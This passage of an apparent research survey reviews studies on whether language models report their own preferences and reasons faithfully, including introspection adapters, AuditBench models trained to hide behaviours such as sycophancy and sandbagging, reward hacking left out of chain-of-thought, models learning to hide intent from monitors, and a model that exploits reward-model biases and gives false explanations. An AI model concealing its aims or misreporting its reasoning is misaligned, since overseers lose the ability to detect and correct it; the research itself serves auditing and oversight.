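An engineer would have to train an estimate for each part, since the copilot learned only their sum. Suppose the copilot rules out any engine setting that scores more than 4 points below the best one and otherwise obeys the player, who is trying to descend. The numbers in this table are invented, and the control part already includes its weight c.

| Situation | Engine setting | Task part | Control part | Total |
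|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and level | Descend | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| High and level | Hover | 52 | 9 | 61 |
| Low and tilted | Descend | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Low and tilted | Hover | 49 | 9 | 58 |

When the lander is high and level, descending has the best total, so the copilot obeys the player. When it is low and tilted, descending is 6 points behind hovering, so the copilot overrides the player. Without the control part, a bonus meant to preserve the player's control, hovering would be 1 point behind descending and the copilot would have obeyed. The bars therefore show the player that this bonus caused the override.

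The labels on the bars could still mislead. "Spread of possible end points" would be a more accurate label for the second part than "your control", but less inviting.

An influence predictor would be less useful here. It can identify a staircase as the source of the penalty, but the bonus for control varies across the whole flight and has no single source.

The kitchen assistant's reward, (φ − φ′) · ψ, is harder to split. It is a sum of products, one for each position in the vectors, so an engineer could draw a bar for each product. But the bars would have no names, and two equally good training runs could give every situation the same reward and produce completely different bars. Suppose φ − φ′ is (1, 0) and ψ is (1, 1). The products are 1 and 0, and the reward is 1. If we rotate both vectors by a quarter turn, to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the products become 0 and 1, but the reward is still 1.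 The contrastive loss uses only such inner products, so it doesn't change either.

The engineer can instead show how the reward assigns scores to particular future states. In the earlier example, a cook has just dropped an onion into a pot. All the probabilities below are invented. Those for the full pot are the same as before, and the scores are calculated the same way.

| Future state | Probability after the onion | Probability over all the cook's likely actions | Score |
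|---|---|---|---|
| The pot is full | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| The cook is holding a plate | 30% | 20% | 0.41 |
| The kitchen looks the same as now | 5% | 40% | −2.08 |
| Anything else | 5% | 20% | −1.39 |

The average score, weighted by the probabilities after the onion, is about 0.61. An engineer could replace each row with a picture of the kitchen, which most users would understand more easily than a vector. Pictures suit the underlying idea, since *Empowerment* (2013) describes the measure as a way to identify preferred states once the agent knows how its surroundings work.

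The full pot is at the top of the list because the cook's action made it much more likely, but a user who sees it there may well conclude that the assistant wants soup. If the cook had dropped the onion into the wrong pot by mistake, a picture of that pot filling up could score just as highly. An honest set of examples should include a case like that. Admoni and colleagues note that how people interpret an agent depends heavily on which examples they see, so an engineer who showed only successful dinners could give a false impression even with accurate scores.

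The table also explains the score for the cook's action, not the assistant's choice. To explain why the assistant waited instead of filling the other pot, the engineer could simulate both choices, as COViz does. The user would then see how much difference the cook's next few actions make in each simulation. The reverse world model might also help, because it doesn't need a reward with named parts.

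Nobody seems to have tested any of this on users. A search of research preprints found no user study on explaining an agent trained on an intrinsic objective. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) is related, but it compares how people and agents explore a Minecraft-like world to learn which objectives make people good at exploring.

Researchers could adapt the design of the Ms. Pacman study by training one kitchen assistant to make soup, another to pursue an inferred goal and a third to increase the cook's effective empowerment, then asking users which is which. Two of Sanneman and Shah's four measures, those that score features and their weights, would be of little use for the third assistant, because its reward has no named features to compare with the user's answer. Researchers could still ask users to demonstrate the behaviour that would score best,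 or to choose between example runs, such as one in which the cook always uses the nearer pot and one in which the cook alternates between two. Users who kept choosing the run the cook would prefer, even when the other scored higher, would have mistaken the assistant's objective for the cook's.

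## Whether language models describe their own preferences and reasons accurately

Unlike the kitchen assistant, a language model can answer questions about itself, and it usually answers fluently whether or not it has any basis for the answer. To check an answer, researchers need a fact about the model that they know but the model couldn't have read or guessed. They can create one by training the model to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour to it. They can then ask the model what it does.

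### Preferences that common sense can't guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with 100 imaginary shoppers in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). Each shopper chooses between two products of the same kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. The products differ on five attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the shopper picks the option with the higher weighted total. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper. These 5,000 examples showed the options and the choices but not the weights.

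Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design with open models. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. His score for a machine x is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is his weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the machine's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. All the numbers in this table are invented.

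| Attribute | Hidden weight | Machine A | Machine B | A fairly accurate report | A common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 40 | −70 |
| Price | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | −80 |
| Drum size | −40 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −10 | 50 |
| Energy use | −20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −30 | −60 |
| Warranty | 80 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50 | 60 |

Machine A scores 54 + 80 − 8 − 10 + 8 = 124 and machine B scores 44, so Samsa chooses A, the noisy, expensive machine with the small drum, although most people would choose B.

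A model might learn to choose as Samsa does without being able to describe his taste. To find the weights it really uses, the researchers give it new pairs of machines and look for the weights wᵢ that best explain its choices under the formula

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢdᵢ))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two machines on attribute i. This has the same form as the reward model's formula for which answer a rater will prefer. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model to imagine making the choice and to state only how heavily it weighs each attribute. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights it states and the weights it uses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. If the model uses Samsa's hidden weights exactly, the fairly accurate report in the table scores 0.94 and the common-sense report scores −0.27.

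The weights are random, so a model is as likely to have learned to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and knowing what people usually like doesn't help it guess. It also can't infer its preferences from its own choices, because those are in separate conversations. If training only partly replaced the model's usual preferences, though, common sense could still help it guess what was left of them. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices.

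The weights stated by the fine-tuned GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, and for GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.50. For the original models' answers, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So the fine-tuned models' stated weights contained some information about their new preferences that general knowledge couldn't supply. That information was far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

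They also asked about 100 new characters whose tastes nobody had instilled, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. This is closer to the situation of an ordinary chat assistant, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If common sense shapes both the choice and the description, the two will agree even if the model knows nothing about how it chooses.

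Every question in the study asked the model to imagine being somebody else. The reports therefore describe how the model chooses when playing a character such as Macbeth, which does not by itself show that it knows its own preferences. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open why the answers were accurate. The model may consult its preferences when asked, or training on the choices may, as a side effect, have given it a tendency to state the matching weights without any introspection.

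### Choosing well long before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues tracked the reports during training to see when they became accurate. They trained adapters for five Qwen3 models (0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters) on the choices of 100 characters with five attributes each, but never on reports. Besides faithfulness, they measured decision performance, the correlation between the weights the model uses and the hidden weights.

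In the 32-billion-weight model, decision performance improved earlier in training than faithfulness. After 1,000 training steps, decision performance was already 0.82, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen slightly to 0.92 and faithfulness had risen to 0.83, though the model had seen only more choices in between. At step 1,000, the model chose well but described its own preferences mostly wrongly, and a developer could not have detected this from its choices alone.

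The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and took this result from the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. It shows that accurate reports can emerge without being trained for, but not that they usually do. With the original settings, every model size reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest began to regain its initial, moderate faithfulness.

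That starting level was probably due to common sense. Before any training on the shoppers' choices, all the models except the smallest described their own choices better than chance, and the larger ones did so more clearly. Training then replaced their ordinary preferences with random ones, and their reports stopped matching their choices. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights then had negative faithfulness, so a user would have done better to assume the opposite of their reports. Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation for this.

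They repeated the experiment with two of Google's Gemma-4 models. Of 15 sampled runs, the only ones that combined strong decisions with faithfulness of 0.8 or more used the larger model, which has 31 billion weights. All the other runs with strong decisions had faithfulness of 0.3 or less. The delay did not recur in Gemma, where faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. There is therefore somewhat better evidence that a large model is needed than that faithfulness improves later than decisions.

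The early collapse in faithfulness also depended on requiring the model to answer immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write out some reasoning before answering, its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training. They evaluated only one run this way, but the result suggests that the model had some of the missing knowledge and didn't use it when answering immediately.

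### Where the preferences are stored

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (64 in the largest Qwen model), each of which works on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from these layers a few at a time to see when the model lost its trained preferences. In the faithful copy from step 3,000, the loss came five or six layers earlier than in the copy from step 1,000. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference sits early enough in the stack for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it.

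The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-weight model, which has 40 layers and had failed to report faithfully when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported its preferences much more faithfully. When they froze the early layers and trained only later ones, faithfulness was around zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights. This experiment is more persuasive than the comparison of copies because the researchers changed which layers could learn the preferences, and the faithfulness of the reports changed as well.

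### Testing for a shared cause

All of these measurements require knowing what the model really does. Atkinson and colleagues also wanted a test that works without that knowledge, by checking whether the report is grounded, meaning that it comes from the process it describes. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the copy from step 1,000 and the other to the copy from step 3,000. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but the early one had a faithfulness below 0.3 and the late one above 0.9.

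They then turned each small adapter up gradually from off to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two long lists of scores, u and v. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 3, 4 and 0 to its choices. If they contribute 4, 3 and 0 to its reports, the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 24/25, or 0.96. If they contribute 0, 0 and 5 to its reports, the similarity is 0, because different parts affect the choices and the reports.

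The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. The faithful adapters contributed most at layer 38 for both reports and choices, while the unfaithful ones contributed most at layer 38 for reports and layer 49 for choices. The researchers confirmed the pattern by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and running the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover a given share of their full effect.

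This test could in principle separate the two coding assistants that both tell users "I care most about speed", one because speed guides its choices and the other because it read a product page, without anyone having to understand the sentence. But it works better on groups than on individual models. Scores varied a lot within the faithful group (a standard deviation of 0.26), and the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence of faithfulness, but say that low similarity is not strong evidence against it. Within the single copy from step 1,000, characters with higher similarity scores also had slightly more faithful reports, but the correlation was only about 0.2 and barely distinguishable from zero. The faithful adapters were also attached to a copy that had trained three times as long, so the groups differed in more than their reports.

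### Habits that fit in one word

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, and found that the models could then describe the tendency they had learned. Plunkett and colleagues point out that neither the training examples nor the conversation contained a description for the models to copy.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller, certain rewards. Another learned to write code with security holes. Others learned to play a game in which they get a person to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the game,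 they asked which of ten listed words the model wanted the user to say.

With adapters throughout the network, the gambling model gave answers that matched its training 100% of the time, the coding model 82%, and the game players 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". A far smaller adapter did nearly as well. An adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

(W + cBA)x

where x is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, B and A are the added ones, and c is a fixed scale. In the smallest version, A is a single row and B a single column. Ax is then just one number, and the adapter can only push the output in the fixed direction B, by a larger or smaller amount. With one such adapter in one layer, the scores were 100%, 85%, 66% and 56%.

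The researchers could also replace the adapter with a single constant vector added to the network's internal numbers. They adjusted this vector only to make the trained behaviour more likely, but it also produced accurate self-descriptions, at 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. The behaviour and the description therefore have a common cause inside the model.

A model's ability to describe its own habits may not be much like self-knowledge. A vector that promotes everything connected with risk could make a model both take gambles and say "risk" when asked what it prefers. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the vector also changes what the model says about other people's attitudes to risk. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for gambling and for writing insecure code point in unrelated directions, and that neither gives a model much ability to describe the other habit. They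 suggest that models may be adopting separate personas and have no unified awareness of themselves.

### Changes that models failed to notice

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered a model's internal activity while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything about its computation had changed. In a similar earlier experiment, Lindsey inserted the vector for a concept into a large model's activity. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

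Ferrara tested eight open models from seven families, with between 0.5 billion and 15 billion weights. Some trials were shams in which he altered nothing. These matter because a model that always answers "yes, something changed" would otherwise get a perfect score. His measure, AUROC, is the probability that a real alteration gets a higher detection score than a sham, with ties counting as half:

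AUROC = P(real > sham) + ½ P(real = sham)

A model that always answers yes produces only ties and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored 0.5007. The sample was large enough to rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points.

The models' internal states nevertheless contained information about the alterations. In two models, a linear probe on those states distinguished altered trials from shams with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident in that answer after real alterations (an AUROC of 0.647). Ferrara concludes that the models fail to put this information into words. A model he had trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the test would have detected the ability in the others if they had it.

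These models were small by current standards. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, models of up to 14 billion weights also couldn't describe their instilled preferences, so Ferrara's result may not hold for larger models. But size isn't the whole explanation, because Bozoukov and colleagues' gambling model had only 9 billion weights and described its habit every time. The experiments also tested different kinds of facts. An instilled preference influences every relevant choice, so the model has many training examples from which to learn to connect the preference with words for it, whereas an experimenter's brief interference resembles nothing in training. The experiments on preferences are more relevant to a user who wants to know an assistant's aims, but Ferrara's result shows that a model can contain a fact and still be unable to state it.

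### Reports that follow a label

A self-report should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this by having four leading models of late 2025 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time with a new requirement. With every action, the models had to describe their state in words and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

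In half of the main runs, the models could also call a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state to baseline". Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain", but the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, they had a tool that checked whether the system was working. The table gives the average change in the rating from the use of each tool to the next action.

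| Model | "Reset" tool | Status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Overall, ratings fell by 1.17 points after a reset, although no run succeeded. GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they were already close to 2. The models chose when to call the reset tool, so they might have called it at moments of peak distress that would have passed anyway. But they also chose when to call the status check, which had much less effect. In further runs, Szeider kept the reset tool's soothing description but made its reply neutral, and the drop was about as large. The models seem to have responded mainly to the tool's description.

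Szeider's data are consistent with two explanations. The models may have written whatever suited the story of a successful reset. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, which they then reported correctly, as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. If the second explanation is right, the report is accurate, but a label can change the state being reported.

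Another set of runs weakens the second interpretation, at least for Grok and Gemini. Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat any talk of strain or baselines as cosmetic. No submissions were succeeding, so a reset gave the models no reason to change a rating. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after a reset. Gemini's fell by 2.41, or by 1.71 if every use of the tool counts equally. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge.

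The ratings concerned distress, but an engineer could adapt the test to cover aims. The engineer could describe the tool as one that will "realign the assistant with the user's priorities", though it would do nothing. If the assistant then described itself as more devoted to the user but behaved the same as before, its descriptions of its aims would have failed in the same way as the distress ratings.

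### Reasoning written during a task

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a different kind of evidence from an answer to a direct question. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report what influences them when asked, whereas studies of written reasoning mostly test whether models mention those influences without being asked, so a model might pass either test and fail the other.

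Researchers usually test whether a model reports its reasons accurately by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model picks C with the hint and something else without it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a complete account of its reasons would mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested six kinds of hint and found that the rate at which models disclosed hints they had used was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes made their stated reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

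The study also looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that the models didn't mention the hacking in their reasoning, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor that read it. The omission is more troubling without such training, which would have given the models a reason to hide the loophole. If the reasoning gives other grounds for the answer, it is a confabulation much like the shoppers' explanations of why they chose the stockings on the right.

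The Anthropic researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, suppose a model uses a hint in half of its answers, mentions it in 20% of those, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. If a reader finds no mention of the hint, the probability that the model used it falls only from 50% to 44%.

Whether a model mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has something to argue against, while a helpful hint fits that working and goes unnoticed. If so, written reasoning would be least informative when an influence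 pushes a model towards an answer it can easily justify. A tendency to please the user could well be such an influence.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models often reveal a plan to exploit the scoring when the exploit takes several steps to work out, but often don't when it is simple. A long plan is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. The survey also reports that reasoning models are more faithful than models that answer directly, though not always faithful.

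Written reasoning is incomplete but still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Penalizing models whose reasoning reveals bad intentions can make that reasoning even less complete. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models under too much pressure of this kind kept exploiting the scoring but learned to hide their intent.

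### Why written reasoning may become less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less useful to a reader. The first is the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down, which can let a model omit its real reasons. The second is the ability to control what its written reasoning looks like, which can let it write something else in their place.

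The ability to work without written reasoning improves as the base model gets better at prediction. The standard measure of prediction is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

where N is the number of tokens in a text and P(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve reasoning that never reaches the page. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning that does. Both are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but together they indicate that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

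Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so this is a side effect of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish how the two measures move together in its own models. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Drawing on those tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

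If a model's reasons no longer appear in its reasoning, asking for them directly becomes more important, but the user has less written evidence to check the answer against.

### What carries over to an intrinsic objective

Of the assistants trained to preserve a person's control, the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues is the most similar to the models in these experiments. It is a language model trained on many examples of where to stop writing, without a statement of the rule. Given the results on gambling and insecure code, it could plausibly report that it writes short, predictable stretches of code. Reporting its cut-off would be harder, more like reporting Samsa's five weights.

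A model could also answer this question from common sense, without knowing its own behavior. Any coding assistant might say "I write the routine parts and leave the decisions to you", including one that had not learned to do so. Researchers could avoid this by training many copies with randomly chosen thresholds, much as Plunkett and colleagues used random weights. One copy might stop when the probability of its code falls below 80%, and another might continue until it falls below 6%. They could train further copies to stop at random points. They would then measure where each copy stops, ask each how predictable code must be before it writes it, and compare the answers with those of the original model.

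An objective like the kitchen assistant's would be a harder test. Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues named the five attributes in their questions, so the model only had to supply the numbers. The reward (φ − φ′) · ψ has no such list, so a language model trained on something similar would have to choose its own words, and the most readily available ones would be the designers' phrase about increasing the user's influence. The pattern would also be more complicated to describe. Samsa likes a noisy machine equally in every choice, but the value of an action under effective empowerment depends on what the user tends to do next. These experiments did not test whether a model can report a preference that depends on someone else's behavior in this way.

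Attribution similarity might still be useful, because it compares computations without needing to label them. Researchers could train an adapter on an intrinsic objective and check whether the parts of the adapter that drive the model's behaviour also drive its description of itself. A high score would suggest that they do, but the description could still be inaccurate. The method has so far worked only on adapters trained on simple weighted preferences, and a commercial assistant's goals may be spread across all of its original weights.

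For such assistants, the most useful facts for checking self-descriptions may come from experiments that have already changed what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues know which of their copies of o3 learned that the grader rewards honesty and which learned the opposite, and measured how often each then kept its promises. If researchers asked both copies how often they keep a promise, accurate answers would differ by almost 80 percentage points for the late version, so identical answers would mean that at least one copy was badly wrong about itself.

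## Training language models to report what they have learned

The largest Qwen model gave accurate self-reports without being trained to. Most of the other models in that research did not, so a developer who wants accurate reports may have to train for them. That training requires correct descriptions of what the model has learned, and nobody has a full list for an ordinary chat model. Researchers get around this by building models with habits they choose.

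### One adapter that makes many models describe themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. One variant downplays fire risks, another mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, and another always picks the cheapest home. To make most of them, the researchers instructed a model to show the habit, discarded the answers that didn't, and trained an adapter on the rest without the instruction. When the habit was a rule for making choices, they also rewrote any answer that stated the rule, so that the variant had no description to copy.

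They then trained one further adapter, the introspection adapter, to work with all the variants. At each step, the computer loads several variants, keeps their own adapters fixed, adds the shared adapter to each and asks a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Training lowers

L(A) = −average of log P(yᵢ | x, variant i with adapter A)

where x is the question and yᵢ is the correct description of variant i, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The same adapter A has to produce a different answer in each variant, so it can't succeed by memorizing one description. The answer has to depend on something in the variant's own weights.

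An adapter trained this way also invents habits, so the researchers added a second stage. They held back a tenth of the variants, let the adapter describe them, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10 against the truth. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions that scored at least two points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. For each pair, a method called direct preference optimization increases

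log [P(better) / P₀(better)] − log [P(worse) / P₀(worse)]

where P is the probability that the current adapter gives a description and P₀ is the probability at the end of the first stage. If the better description becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, this quantity rises from 0 to log 4, or 1.39.

The adapter seems to bring out information that the variants already contain. When the researchers replaced it with a single constant vector in one layer of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the model still described its habits correctly 2.38 times as often as it did without help, and one vector can hardly store hundreds of descriptions. Adapters also worked better in larger Qwen models, which correctly described habits left out of the adapter's training 77.3% of the time at 14 billion weights, compared with 37.7% at 0.6 billion. Without an adapter, the models stayed below 10%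 at every size. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, which requires privileged access.

### Models that keep their habits secret

A harder test uses models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours. One version defers to users even when they are wrong, another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, through sample conversations or through 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 ×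 2).

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model using one extra tool and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses to be right. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. The current version of AuditBench lists a stronger competing tool, at 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many fragments of plain text, and the target continues them outside the chat format, where its training in secrecy has less effect. If the figures are comparable, the adapter leads by only one percentage point. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone.

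The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but the marking was generous. For example, one model gives weight to animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Under the marking instructions, "I will consistently reference animal welfare" counts as a correct description of this model, even though it omits the withholding, which a user would surely want to know about.

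Wrong descriptions are a bigger problem. Shenoy and colleagues call the false positive rate high and say that the adapter tends to wrongly report habits like the ones in its training set, but they give an figure only for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. One version of the adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two models that do sandbag, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such answer would raise the probability that a given model does from 10% to about 19%, which is a reason to look more closely but not much more.

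Steering a model towards honesty in general can make false admissions more common. One of the AuditBench tools adds a vector associated with honest answers to a model's internal activity. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with no tool.

### An adapter made for a single model

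Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to reduce such inventions by training a separate adapter for each model they examined. Their method, SAR, requires the model and the data it learned the habit from. At several layers, SAR averages the model's internal activity over prompts from that data and subtracts the average over ordinary prompts. The difference is a vector v, which should represent what the model learned to do on the special data.

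A model that gets a question about itself usually falls back on stock phrases about being helpful, and v has little effect on the answer. SAR trains an adapter that keeps v active while the model answers. It lowers the sum

L = L_text + max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)) + 10 × max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

where h is the model's internal activity during the answer, and the last two terms are averages over layers. The first term keeps the answer close to normal English. The second disappears once the cosine between h and v reaches 0.2. The third deals with an odd side effect, which is that a model with too strong a French signal may answer in French instead of reporting that it does so. The vector s separates describing a style from performing it, and the term applies a penalty when the cosine with s falls below a threshold τ.

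The researchers tested SAR on eight versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an introspection adapter. The share of SAR's individual answers that were right could be much lower, because if each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. SAR's answers described an invented habit 29% of the time, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Independent raters who checked the automated marking found a smaller gap, with the introspection adapter inventing habits 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR.

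The introspection adapter was also erratic. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English answers and 0.00 on one that switches to French altogether. When the researchers taught the first habit again with different adapter settings, the score fell to 0.10. Since introspection adapters improve with model size, the one for the 70-billion-weight Llama may be more consistent.

Because SAR uses the training data, its reports could just be summaries of that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on copies of a model saved at five points while it was learning to answer in French after a secret code, with the same data throughout. At the first two points, the model had seen many examples but had learned little of the habit, and SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08. Once the model had mostly learned to switch to French, the hit rate was above 0.50. SAR could have summarized the data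 from the start, so the later rise in its hit rate shows that its reports depend on what the model has learned.

One model that caused particular trouble had learned to answer questions about numbers with the old names of formerly German cities, and had then begun to bring up German nationalist history unprompted in other conversations. The German signal was present even on ordinary prompts, so subtracting the ordinary average removed much of the signal SAR was meant to detect. The researchers had to take the average from the model before this training. Shenoy and colleagues had a similar problem. Their adapter described two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were new to the model, but in only 8% and 10% when the model had them before the adapter's training began.

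This matters when a user asks an assistant about its aims, because an aim that shapes everything the assistant does would always be present, and there might be no ordinary activity to compare it with. SAR's tests also covered only models that had learned from examples. Commercial assistants acquire many of their tendencies through reinforcement learning, where no examples demonstrate the tendency in advance.

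### Fifty-two habits and one aim

Most of these models have a single habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model whose habits served an aim. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench*.

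Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it to predict documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that state countries' populations in brackets, put chocolate in recipes, recommend films or urge people to vote. They then generated several answers to each of many prompts and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited the most biases. They left five biases out of this second stage, so the model had encountered those only in the documents. It came to exploit those five more often too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of tricks.

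For one of the 52 biases, the documents claim that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. A model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to hide that it pursues them, and the researchers trained the model to hide this in the last stage.

The effect is visible when a user asks the model why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the last stage, the model attributes the habit to biases in the reward models used to train it. After that stage, it has the same habit but calls the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful", which sounds more natural but is false.

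Shenoy and colleagues attached their introspection adapter to this model and asked it 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. It had never been rewarded for one of the 16. But none of its answers stated that it was optimizing for reward-model scores.

The adapter's training may explain the omission. Each variant in the training set had one main habit to report, so the adapter was never trained to report an aim shared by dozens of habits. The concealment training may also explain it, since it punished talk of reward models more directly than talk of topics such as chocolate. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training an adapter to report the aim of models whose habits do share one, or by attaching the present adapter to the copy of the model from before the concealment training.

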